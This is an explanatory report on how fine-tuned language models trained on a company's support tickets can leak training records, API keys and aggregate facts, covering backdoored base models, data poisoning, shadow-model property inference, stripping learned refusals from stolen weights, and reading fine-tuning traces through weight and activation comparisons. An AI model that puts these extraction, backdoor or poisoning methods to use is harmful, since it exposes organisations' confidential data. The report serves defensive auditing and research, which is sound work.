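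The attack also depends on the developer penalising errors in the questions as well as the answers during training, which was the default in a popular training program that Zhang and colleagues used. When they penalised only errors in the answers, the attack largely failed, and the best of ten attempts matched 14% of a real question on average, down from 64%. For the support desk, the questions are employees' descriptions of what has gone wrong, which can be as revealing as the technicians' replies. An attacker who recovers a question can also put it to the model to see what it answers.

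In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a later test of the same attack, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) recovered only 0.2% to 5.7% of the questions almost word for word from their own backdoored models. They fine-tuned for three passes, compared with Zhang and colleagues' five, and drew far fewer answers, about 100 per topic or opening word. The questions in their two main datasets were also longer, averaging 64 and 170 tokens. But their rates were also low on a finance dataset that both teams used, where questions averaged only 12 tokens. The 76.3% figure is therefore evidence of what a determined supplier can achieve, but a poor guide to what will usually happen.

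Furukawa and Oprea's comparison models are more useful to an owner who has no reason to suspect a backdoor. They fine-tuned ordinary models and asked them for questions on various topics, or with various opening words, without using any of the private text. The models reproduced 1.2% to 3.1% of the training questions almost word for word. Before fine-tuning, the same models had produced at most 0.8%, so most of the matches came from fine-tuning rather than luck. The questions came from public datasets, not company secrets, but the result shows that an attacker who knows little more than the subject can recover a few per cent of the records.

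The researchers' own attack assumed an attacker who contributes to the training data. They added 100 examples to about 5,000 others to train the model to give out questions on request. On the mathematics and programming data, this raised the recovery rate for other people's questions to between 1.3% and 8.4%. For one model, drawing ten times as many answers increased the rate from 6.5% to 19.3%, as expected from the formula for repeated tries. At the support desk, anyone who can file tickets can contribute to the training data, although a ticket system may give them less control over the final record than the researchers had.

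### Access keys in computer code

Support tickets often include code, which sometimes contains API keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker with text-only access could recover such keys. Their controlled test, on models they had trained themselves, supports very different conclusions from their much smaller test on commercial systems.

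For the controlled test, the researchers took 100 keys for each of five services, including OpenAI, Google and the payment company Stripe, and placed each key in a piece of code that calls the service. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each on this code. To simulate an attacker who did not have the exact training text, they altered the code, for example by renaming variables or changing comments, and asked the models to complete it.

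Taking the target model's most likely answer recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys out of 100, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues' method recovered 35 to 49. It uses the target's answers to train a second model on the attacker's own computer, then searches the second model for more keys. This requires fewer requests to the target, so limiting requests gives less protection than an owner might expect.

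The method recovered between 56 and 65 of the Google keys but only between 6 and 17 of the OpenAI keys. One possible reason is that the OpenAI keys are longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

The attack also produced many false keys. Even after the researchers filtered out implausible candidates, only about 24% of the remaining Google keys and about 2% of the remaining OpenAI keys were real. An attacker could check a key by trying it on the service, but each failed attempt might alert the service or the key's owner.

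This test is strong evidence of memorisation, because the researchers generated the keys privately and knew exactly what they had put into training. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the training set for each service was small and every record contained a key. In the support desk's 40,000 tickets, keys would be much rarer and the text around them more varied.

For the second test, Zhao and colleagues gave the same piece of code to three systems that were already in use. Qwen3-27B produced three keys, GPT-Codex 5.3 one and Claude Haiku 4.5 two. All six matched keys already public on GitHub, which suggests that the models had not invented them. The researchers did not try the keys, for ethical reasons, so the test does not show whether they still worked.

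The test of commercial systems shows that deployed models can output real keys despite their developers' safeguards, but six examples do not establish a recovery rate. Anyone could have found these keys by searching GitHub, so the test does not show that an outsider can extract a secret that exists only in a company's private training data. The evidence for that comes from the controlled test.

### What a thief would already know

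All of these studies gave the attacker something to start from, and someone who steals the support desk's model might not have it.

| Study | What the attacker had | Whether a thief would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Batan Arachchige and colleagues | The training text with the sensitive values removed | Rarely, unless the thief is an insider or has seen redacted tickets |
| Li and Wang | Token probabilities, and all or part of each question or answer | The probabilities, yes, if they have the weights; the questions only roughly |
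| Zhang and colleagues | A secret instruction built into the base model | Only if the thief supplied the base model or learned the instruction from whoever did |
| Furukawa and Oprea, ordinary models | The general subject of the training data, or common opening words | Yes |
| Furukawa and Oprea, their own attack | The subject, and some examples of their own in the training data | Possibly, if the thief can file tickets |
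| Zhao and colleagues | Altered versions of the code around each key | Partly, since services publish standard code for calling them |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues give the example of an insider who can query a model that several organisations have trained on their pooled threat reports, logs and data on software flaws. The insider recovers details such as internal addresses or unpatched software. An outsider could be equally well placed to do this if a company trained a model on full incident reports and published redacted ones, because the published text would supply the same kind of openings the researchers used.

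An outsider can also work out a lot about the tickets. Many support desks use commercial software with standard forms, so the headings and automatic phrases in a ticket are easy to find. A thief with the weights can have the model write thousands of tickets, as Huang and colleagues did with medical conversations, learn from them how the technicians usually phrase a reply, and use those phrases as openings. The company should not rely for long on a thief not knowing what its records look like.

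A good audit therefore tests the same records with different amounts of help. The auditor can first give the model the true opening of each record, then an opening that uses only the standard form and typical phrases, and finally only the subject. If the model recovers 20% of passwords with true openings and none with typical ones, an insider is a much greater danger than an outsider. If the two rates are close, an outsider can recover almost as much as an insider. The auditor should report the number of tries with each rate, because recovering nothing in 10,000 tries is much stronger evidence that the records are safe than recovering nothing in one.

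The owner shouldn't wait for these results before changing a password that appears in the training data, because a failed extraction doesn't prove the password is safe. The audit is most useful for information the company cannot quickly change, and for deciding whether the next version of the model is fit to release.

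## Inferring facts about the organisation as a whole

A model that never reproduces a training record can still reveal how common some kinds of record were. For example, an attacker could use the support desk's model to estimate what share of the tickets mention failed updates, outages or unpaid overtime. This is called property inference, and an audit that recovers no passwords from the model provides little evidence about this risk.

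### Estimating a share and choosing between two possibilities

Huang and colleagues define the attacker's target as the share of records with some property. For *n* records, let *P*(*x*) be 1 if record *x* has the property and 0 if it does not. The share is

*r* = (*P*(*x*₁) + *P*(*x*₂) + … + *P*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

If 12,000 of the 40,000 tickets mention a failed update, *r* is 0.3, and an attacker who estimates 0.26 is off by four percentage points.

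Most earlier work asked the attacker only to choose between two possibilities. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, describe this as a game. The trainer and the attacker both know two possible sources of data, such as a support desk where 10% of tickets concern failed updates (A) and one where 30% do (B). The trainer secretly picks one at random, draws a training set from it, trains a model and hands the model over. The attacker then guesses which source the trainer used. The attacker's advantage is

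|probability of guessing A when A is true − probability of guessing A when B is true|

An attacker who guesses A 80% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when B is true has an advantage of 0.6. Blind guessing gives an advantage of zero.

In this game the attacker learns about the process that produced the records, which is usually what they care about. The difference between the process and the records is small for large data sets. If failed updates cause 30% of all problems at the company, their share of 40,000 randomly drawn tickets will usually be within half a point of 30%. In a set of 200 tickets, their share could easily be six points off.

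The definition also covers facts other than shares. Suri and Evans trained models to sort computer science papers by subject, using the network of citations between them. They could reliably tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on a network averaging 13 links per paper rather than 12 or 14. An attacker might similarly want to know how many other machines a typical server at the company connects to.

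### How shadow models work

The attacker cannot see the training data, but they can train models of their own on data whose make-up they know, and learn how that make-up affects a model. Researchers call these practice models shadow models. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, first described the attack. Against the support desk's model, it would work like this:

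1. The attacker collects tickets that resemble the company's and separates those that mention a failed update from those that do not.
2. From these they assemble training sets with known shares of failed updates, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, and keep the sets alike in other respects.
3. They train several shadow models on each share, following the company's own training method as closely as they can. Having several models per share helps to separate the effect of the share from chance differences between models.
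4. They describe every shadow model with a list of numbers. If they have weight access, the list can be the weights themselves. With text-only access, it can be how often certain words appear in the model's answers.
5. They train another model, called a meta-classifier, to predict the share from the list.
6. They make the same list for the company's model and give it to the meta-classifier, which returns an estimate.

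For a choice among several possibilities, the attacker trains one group of shadow models for each, as *Lessons Learned* (2022) explains.

The attack depends on the shadow models differing from the company's model only in the fact the attacker wants to infer. If the attacker's tickets come from a hospital and the company is a bank, the meta-classifier may respond to the difference in vocabulary. Berthold's (2025) thesis, *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, points out that earlier experiments often gave the attacker data very similar to the victim's, which a real attacker may not have.

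### A mining detector and unpatched machines

The published case closest to a company's security weaknesses is in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018). The researchers studied a classifier that recognises Bitcoin mining, the heavy computing that earns the cryptocurrency. It used data from performance counters, which record events inside a processor. A company might use such a classifier to catch people mining on its machines without permission.

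Ganju and colleagues found that the classifier also revealed whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not see. The patches affected processor performance, which is probably why they left a trace in the counters and then in the weights. The classifier was built to detect mining, so its owner would have had no reason to think it could reveal whether the company had patched its machines.

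The attacker in this case had access to the model's weights and only had to decide whether the machines were patched or unpatched. The target was a fully connected network, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the networks that Ganju and colleagues attacked as relatively shallow, so they were far simpler than a language model. The result also applies to the machines as they were when the logs were recorded, and the company may have patched them since.

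Facts are harder to read from weights because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour. A layer of 32 neurons has about 10³⁵ possible orders, so two equivalent models can look completely different to a meta-classifier. Ganju and colleagues designed their meta-classifier to ignore the order.

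The paper's abstract gives no accuracy for the patching case. The best guide to the method's reliability is its performance on a model trained on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. According to Suri and Evans, the 2018 study reported 97% accuracy in telling whether women made up 38% or 65% of the training data.

Suri and Evans reproduced that result, then ran a stricter version of the test in which the attacker and the victim shared no records, the training sets were the same size, and the proportion of high earners stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the original accuracy may therefore have come from other differences between the training sets. The method was still right 99% of the time in an easier case, where it had to tell a training set with no white people from one that was 87% white.

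The stricter tests also showed that an attacker may not need the weights. Suri and Evans tried a much simpler method, which compares the target model's accuracy on test data with that of shadow models trained on each possible source. It used 50 shadow models for each source, while the meta-classifier had a pool of 1,000. It was right 63% of the time for women and 92% for race, but in other tests it failed where the meta-classifier succeeded. An owner who tests one property with one method can't assume that the result holds for other properties or methods.

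Most of these experiments use equal numbers of models of each kind, which makes a given accuracy sound more useful than it may be in practice. Suppose one company in ten has unpatched machines, and an attack gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of company. Out of 100 companies, it would correctly flag nine of the ten with unpatched machines and wrongly flag nine of the other 90. Only half of the flagged companies would have unpatched machines. With 62% accuracy, a flag would raise the chance of unpatched machines from 10% to about 15%. An attacker choosing among many possible victims could still find that helpful.

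Other security models may have the same weakness. In the thesis *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, Ganju (2018) warned that classifiers trained to spot anomalies in network logs could leak data about the network. The tests listed in the abstract used artificial data, census data and images of handwritten digits, so the warning is a plausible extension of the results but has less evidence behind it than the mining case.

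### A spam filter and negative emails

An attacker who can add records to the training data can make a model reveal much more. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar tested this in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), using spam filters trained on emails from Enron. The attacker wanted to know whether 5% or 10% of the training emails were negative in tone, as judged by an automatic tool. They could add their own emails before training, a technique called poisoning. After training, they could submit 500 emails to the filter and see only whether it called each one spam.

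An attacker who supplied about 10% of the training data gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, but the attack worked poorly when the attacker supplied none.

A simplified calculation shows how the added emails help the attacker. Suppose the filter trains on 2,000 emails, including 100 from the attacker that are all negative in tone and labelled as spam. Suppose also that the filter treats all negative emails the same, and that 20% of the negative emails that didn't come from the attacker are spam.

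| | 5% of genuine emails are negative | 10% of genuine emails are negative |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine negative emails | 95 | 190 |
| Genuine negative emails labelled spam | 19 | 38 |
| All negative emails labelled spam | 119 of 195 (61%) | 138 of 290 (48%) |
| What the filter does with a negative email | Blocks it | Lets it through |

The rarer negative emails are among the company's own, the more the attacker's emails outweigh them. The attacker then only has to check whether the filter blocks a negative email. Real emails vary, so Chase and colleagues looked for ones that would be hard to classify, and used shadow models to learn which of the filter's decisions were informative.

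Adding more emails doesn't always help the attacker. If the attacker contributed 300 of the 2,000 emails in this example, the filter would block negative emails in both cases, and the attacker would learn nothing. Chase and colleagues found that their attack on the tone of emails became less accurate beyond a certain amount of poisoning.

To explain why such attacks matter, the researchers give the example of a company whose emails turn negative near the end of a financial quarter, which could mean that it is performing below expectations. They didn't test this. Their experiment distinguished between two fixed shares of negative emails, which they had set themselves. It did not track how the tone of the emails changed over time or compare it with the company's finances.

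To detect such a change, an attacker would have to poison multiple versions of the filter, each trained on emails from a different period. They would also have to rule out other reasons for the gloom, such as a dispute with a supplier or an unpopular office move. A competitor or an investor betting against the company might still find a rise from 5% to 10% worth investigating.

Whether an attacker could supply a tenth of the data depends on how the company collects it. An attacker would have to file more than 4,000 tickets at the support desk, which somebody would probably notice. Chase and colleagues consider a group of small companies that pool their emails to train a shared filter. Any one of them could easily contribute a tenth of the emails and use the finished filter to learn about its competitors.

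The same study suggests that a classifier is less likely to reveal facts unrelated to its task if nobody has poisoned its training data. The researchers gave each record a random label unrelated to the rest of the data, then tried to infer how common a given label was. Ganju and colleagues' method, which uses the model's weights but no poisoning, was barely better than chance. Chase and colleagues' method, which uses poisoning, was almost always right. A company that controls its training data therefore has some protection for facts that don't affect what its classifier predicts.

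### Counting in text that the model generates

With a language model, the attacker can measure the property more directly by having the model write many new records and counting how many have it. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) used this approach on image generators, for example to estimate the composition of the set of faces used to train one. Huang and colleagues adapted it to language models in their study of patient-doctor conversations.

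They fine-tuned three models: Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 3, and Pythia, an open model made for research. To test how well an attacker could infer the share of female patients, they made training sets of 6,500 conversations in which that share was 30%, 50% or 70%. They trained one set of models on whole conversations and another only on the doctors' replies, with the patients' messages supplied as input.

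They then compared four attack methods. The simplest was to ask the model outright what percentage of patients in its training data were women. Another was to generate 2,000 texts from each of three general openings, such as a greeting to the doctor, and have GPT-4o label the patient's gender in each text. The other two used 35 or more shadow models. One measured how often certain words appeared in generated text, and the other measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

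The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, as a range across the models. The last row, added for comparison, is the error of an attacker who ignores the model and always answers 50%.

| Method | Trained on replies only | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 13 to 15 | 13 to 16 |
| Counting in generated text | 14 to 27 | 1 to 4 |
| Shadow models, word frequency | 9 to 13 | 3 to 4 |
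| Shadow models, perplexity | 19 to 21 | 8 to 18 |
| Always answering 50% | 13 | 13 |

Asking the models outright for the share was no more accurate than always answering 50%. Pythia gave no usable answer. The two Llama models did well only when the true share was 50%, which suggests that they gave much the same answer whatever their training data contained.

Asking a model can also produce an accurate answer by luck, which could lead an attacker to overrate the method. In another test, Huang and colleagues trained models on 50,000 conversations, of which 12.7% concerned digestive disorders. When they asked Llama 1 for that figure, its answer was within 0.2 percentage points. But it was about nine points off for childbirth, which came up in 10.6% of conversations, and about eight points off for mental disorders, which came up in 5.1%.

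These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-3.5's partial success in recognising a biased coin suggests that a current model might do better. For now, an employee who asks the support assistant how many machines are unpatched learns very little from the answer, even if it is a confident percentage.

When the models had trained on whole conversations, counting in generated text required only a small sample. With Llama 3, 500 texts were enough to bring the average error below two points. An attacker could collect that many from an ordinary chat service without drawing much attention.

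The same method did worse than a fixed guess on gender when the models had trained only on the replies. Patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages, which these models never had to predict. Diagnoses come up in both the patient's message and the doctor's reply, and the method could estimate them after either kind of training. For Llama 3, the error for mental disorders was 0.6 points after training on whole conversations and 1.4 points after training on replies.

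Training the support desk's model only on technicians' replies would therefore hide some facts better than others. Complaints about overtime appear mostly in employees' messages, so their frequency would be harder to infer. Failed updates come up in both employees' messages and technicians' instructions, so a thief could probably still estimate their share.

Shadow models based on word frequency did best when the models had trained only on replies. The useful words were obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female" after training on whole conversations, but after training on replies alone they included medical terms such as "ovaries", which a doctor might use without mentioning the patient's gender. An attacker would probably not have thought of all these words without the shadow models.

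This method requires much more of the attacker, including similar data, knowledge of the training method and a very large number of generated texts. When Huang and colleagues used Llama 3 for the shadow models and Llama 1 for the target, the error rose from about 7 to about 20 points for models trained only on replies, but changed little for models trained on whole conversations. A company that trains only on replies therefore gains some protection by not revealing its base model, but a thief with the weights can often work out which one it is.

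Rare properties are harder to judge. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on medical calculations, where 3%, 5% or 7% of the examples used a formula for kidney function. Always guessing 5% gave an average error of 1.3 percentage points. When the models had trained on whole examples, counting how often the formula appeared in generated text reduced the error only to 1.0 points, and using shadow models reduced it to 0.9. When the models had trained only on the answers, counting was off by about 21 points, so the formula must have appeared far more often in the generated text than in the training data. An attacker who already knows what is normal for the industry may therefore learn little about a rare problem from the model, unless the company is far from normal.

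### Sampling error and the influence of the base model

Suppose a thief has the support desk's model write 500 tickets and finds that 60 of them, or 12%, mention outages. If the tickets are independent samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The thief might conclude that between 9% and 15% of the company's tickets mention outages. With 2,000 generated tickets, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points.

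But this margin covers only random variation in the tickets the model generates. It applies to how often the model writes about outages, which may differ from how often the company's employees did, because fine-tuning may not completely remove the base model's own tendencies.

Suppose the base model mentions outages in 4% of the tickets it writes, and fine-tuning moves it halfway towards the true share. If the fine-tuned model mentions outages in 12% of its tickets, the true share is 20%. But if the base model mentions them in 20% of tickets, the same 12% would mean the true share is only 4%. The thief could not work out which is right by generating a million tickets, since that would only confirm the 12%.

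The experiments with patients show this clearly. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the conversations Llama 3 generated were about childbirth. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it avoid the subject. In the whole conversations used for fine-tuning, the share was 10.6%. After that training, the share in the model's output still differed from this by 4.6 percentage points on average, so it was probably about 6%. With 6,000 generated texts, the sampling margin would have been only about 0.6 points.

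An estimate can also be accurate by coincidence, if the base model's existing tendency is close to the true figure. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients in Llama 1's conversations were women. When it was fine-tuned on replies to patients who were 70% women, counting patients by gender in its generated text gave an error of only 1.5 points. When the true share was 30%, the error was 36.5 points, because the model was still writing about women roughly two-thirds of the time.

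A thief who knows the base model can check for this by giving it the same openings and counting again. If the base model writes about outages 4% of the time and the fine-tuned model 12%, fine-tuning has probably raised the figure, and the true share of outage documents in the fine-tuning data may be higher than 12%. To estimate that share properly, the thief would need shadow models made from the same base.

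Labelling causes errors of its own. Suppose the program that reads the generated tickets misses 10% of those that mention outages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the model mentions outages 8% of the time, the program will report

0.9 × 8% + 0.05 × 92% ≈ 12%

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* found a similar problem with images. One of its attacks was much less accurate when it used a labeller trained on a different collection of photographs, although a labeller trained on another collection worked well.

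Even a perfect estimate describes the tickets, not the company's machines. Employees file a ticket when something goes wrong, so even if 30% of tickets concern failed updates, it does not follow that 30% of machines are out of date. One faulty update might have prompted hundreds of tickets, while a server that nobody has updated for years might never have caused any. An attacker can use the figure to decide where to look, but would still have to confirm that the weakness exists.

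### The dispute over how much this matters

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference is not a significant threat to privacy. Learning that most people in a data set are women reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Examples from the research seem to support this, such as inferring whether a classifier was trained on noisy images and whether its training data included Google traffic. He makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. If a phone's data set contains only its owner's health measurements, inferring a property of that data set reveals something about the owner.

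More broadly, Domingo-Ferrer worries that European rules treat releasing a trained model as almost as risky as releasing the data. He thinks this pushes developers towards protections, such as differential privacy, that can make models much less accurate. If the only aim is to protect individuals, his argument is persuasive for most of the cases in this section, since neither the Bitcoin-mining detector nor the Enron filter revealed anything about a particular person.

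An organisation has different things to lose, which Domingo-Ferrer mentions only briefly, conceding that a disclosure "may cause some embarrassment" to the model's producer. Knowing that a company's machines lack the patches for Meltdown and Spectre could help someone attack them. Berthold suggests that a competitor might want to learn which sales channel a company relies on most. Chase and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that reveals how many transactions of each type a financial company handles. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) counts facts about a whole data set as confidential when they relate to proprietary information that the data set's owner does not want to share.

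A stronger objection is that attacks under realistic conditions may reveal too little to be useful. Berthold notes that choosing between two possibilities gives the attacker only a little information, and the fall from 97% to 62% accuracy under stricter conditions supports this. The objection applies less to counting in generated text, which needs no similar data and can produce a percentage. However, Huang and colleagues tested that method on models they had fine-tuned themselves on public medical data. None of this research shows that anyone has used property inference to harm a real company.

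Another practical question is which facts an owner can hope to hide. Suri and Evans observe that property inference is hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, since a useful model has to capture the statistics of its data. Huang and colleagues reply that only a few facts are usually confidential, and that these often have little to do with the model's purpose. For example, a customer-service model does not need to capture the fact that most customers have low incomes.

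The support desk's model fits that description only in part. It could do its job just as well without reflecting how often employees complain about overtime. But it can't suggest likely remedies without information about which problems are common, and that information also reveals the company's weaknesses.

The owner can at least measure this exposure. It should choose the few facts that would do the most damage if exposed, such as the share of tickets about failed updates or about one supplier's product. It should then have both the base model and the fine-tuned model generate tickets, and compare the shares in each set with the true shares in its own tickets. If the fine-tuned model's share is much closer to the truth than the base model's, a thief could probably learn that fact. The owner should test several facts whose true shares differ widely, since a single close match may be luck.

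## What an attacker learns from the weights themselves

Anyone who can query the support desk's model can have it write tickets, then count how many mention failed updates. A thief who has copied the weights can also do several things that no chat service allows.

### What a private copy adds to conversation

Suppose the model produces an old administrator password once in 100,000 tries on average. An employee limited to 1,000 prompts a day on the company's service would need about 100 days to make that many tries, and the log could show every one. A thief running a stolen copy on a machine that generates ten short answers a second would need less than three hours, and the company would see none of it. One good graphics card is enough to hold a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

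The company may also run software around the model that blocks suspicious prompts or removes anything resembling a password from the answers. That software isn't part of the weights, so the thief's copy runs without it. Any refusals the model learned in training do come with the weights, but the thief can try to remove them with further training.

A thief who runs a stolen language model can also record the activations at every layer, whereas a chat service returns only the final text. Activations are the lists of a thousand or more numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer.

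Activations can contain information that the model does not state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to keep a secret and found that auditors could extract it from the models' internal states even when the models did not state it. Reading these states helped less when the auditors asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse such a question without drawing on the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it.

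Finally, a thief can compare the stolen model with the public model it was built from. Everything the model learned from the company's records is in the difference between the two sets of weights. But that difference can consist of billions of small numbers, which nobody can read directly, so researchers have looked for ways to describe it in words.

### How the Activation Difference Lens works

In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. Against the support desk's model, it would work like this:

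1. The attacker collects 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with IT support, and runs both the base model and the stolen model on the start of each passage.
2. Halfway through each model's layers, they record the activations for each of the first five tokens.
3. For each of the five positions, they subtract the base model's activations from the stolen model's and average the result over all the passages. If *f* is the stolen model's list of activations and *b* is the base model's, the result is *d* = average of (*f* − *b*). The effects of individual passages largely cancel out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning changed everywhere.
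4. They translate *d* into words. One technique treats *d* as if it came from the model's last layer and checks which tokens it makes likely. Another inserts *d* into the model while the model is repeating words, and records which word comes out.
5. They add an enlarged copy of *d* to the stolen model's activations while it answers everyday questions. This technique, called steering, pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

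The researchers asked a model they knew had been trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist. When they steered it, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the translated words included "culinary" and "masterful". Depending on the kind of test model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject at the most revealing of the five positions.

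A fine-tuned model can reveal its training subject even when it is processing unrelated text. The researchers suggest that if every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its penalty for wrong predictions by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along *d* with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The trace therefore seems to be a side effect of training too heavily on one subject.

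### What the comparison revealed about 33 test models

The researchers tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on made-up documents to learn a set of false facts, six were trained on harmful advice, and six were trained to play a guessing game in which they concealed a word. The last was trained only on lists of numbers, but the training still made it favour cats in its answers.

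An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. Some versions of the agent received the translated words and the steered answers, and could ask the base and fine-tuned models up to five questions. Others received neither, but could ask up to 50 questions. A second AI model, which had the correct answers, graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as the oven temperature in the baking documents.

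| What the agent had | Grade 2 or more (broad subject) | Grade 4 or more (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the comparison, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Results of the comparison, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The roughly 30-fold advantage on details is less precise than it looks, because a few more lucky guesses by the chat-only agent would have cut it sharply. But even without asking any questions, the agent with the comparison did far better than the chat-only agent.

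It also identified the model that favoured cats without asking it any questions. Since that model's training data consisted only of numbers, the comparison can reveal a trait that doesn't appear in the training records.

A weaker agent, running on GPT-5 Chat, identified the broad subject of 97% of the models with the comparison but only 12% without it. The stronger agent therefore did much better than the weaker one when limited to chat, but no better when it had the comparison. The agents available at the end of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, so an attacker with only text access may now be able to identify more of these subjects than the table shows.

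A company would gain little by hiding which version of a public model it started from. Developers often release both a raw model and a version trained to chat. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw version instead of the chat version. They tested this only on false-fact models, using two base models.

### Whether a company's fine-tuning is narrow enough to read

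The training data in these tests was extremely narrow. For the false facts, each model learned from about 40,000 documents that all supported the same few claims. When the researchers mixed in 4,000 passages of general web text, the trace became much weaker. With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing sometimes made the training less effective, as with the smallest Llama model, which learned the false facts less well.

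More realistic training left fainter traces. The researchers compared three raw models with their chat versions, which developers had trained on many kinds of conversation, and found little or nothing they could make sense of. The traces were small in three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and remote-sensing images, but an agent given only the results of the comparison still did better than a chat-only agent that had asked 50 questions. Neither agent could send the models images, which particularly limited the chat-only agent.

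How easily an attacker can read a habit from a model's weights can depend as much on how the company trained the model as on what the habit is about. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small test models with odd habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits were still much easier to read in some models than in others. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the model's original training data, often made it harder to read, as did having a new model learn the habit from another model's answers.

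Those results suggest that the success rate would be lower than 91% on most companies' models. But attackers can also use methods other than the Activation Difference Lens, and two of these have found traces after broader training.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that a base model and its fine-tuned version gave to each possible next token. They ran both models on unrelated text, listed the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most at each position, and counted how often each token appeared in these lists. They suggest using 1,000 passages and 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 lists. If a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each would appear in about 0.07% of the lists by chance, so a product name that appears in 10% of them stands out.

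This method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much general text as fine-tuning text. Mixing in general data therefore hides the subject less well than it appeared to in the earlier experiments. However, this comparison used only models fine-tuned on baking, all from the same small base model.

Kocher and colleagues' test on a much larger model is closer to what an attacker would face. Other researchers had trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers, and to conceal them. The words that Kocher and colleagues found pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. One belief was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists. Someone who did not already know the beliefs would learn that chocolate mattered,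 but not why. Likewise, a thief who found the name of a remote-access product would not learn from it what was wrong with the company's installation.

What the attacker learns also depends on the text they choose. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Similarly, text about computer networks might bring out more from the support desk's model than random web pages would.

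In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculated the directions in which each layer had changed most. They then ran a million chat transcripts through the fine-tuned model, picked out the ones that matched each direction most and least strongly, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those had in common.

The researchers applied this to three public chat models that had been through broad fine-tuning, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, 26 of the directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in each of the others. When given 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

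OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check which subjects had left a trace. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the examples they sampled, but left three directions. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% and left none. An attacker who finds no sign of a subject therefore can't conclude that it is absent from the company's records. The method is also limited to subjects that occur in the transcripts the attacker supplies, and few public chats resemble a company's internal tickets.

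The field is still changing quickly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning in plain language, though only as a proof of concept (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*). Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that each kind of comparison could miss a trace because of choices made in training, and that no single method could overcome all of those choices (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*).

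The support desk's tickets are more varied than the baking documents but less varied than general chat. They share a format, a set of products and a writing style, but describe thousands of different problems. A thief could probably use these methods to learn what most of the tickets have in common, including the names of the main products, but would be much less likely to discover a neglected payroll server mentioned in only 20 tickets.

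This model's subject is hardly a secret, since it would talk about IT support to anyone who asked. The comparison is more dangerous when a model's everyday behaviour gives no hint of what it learned. If the company had fine-tuned its general writing assistant on a few hundred documents about an unannounced takeover, an outsider who chatted with the assistant might never think to ask about takeovers, but the comparison could still suggest the subject.

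### Substitutes for the training data

A thief might hope to recover the training documents themselves. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the training data's effect an attacker could reproduce using the base model, the fine-tuned model and a large collection of public text.

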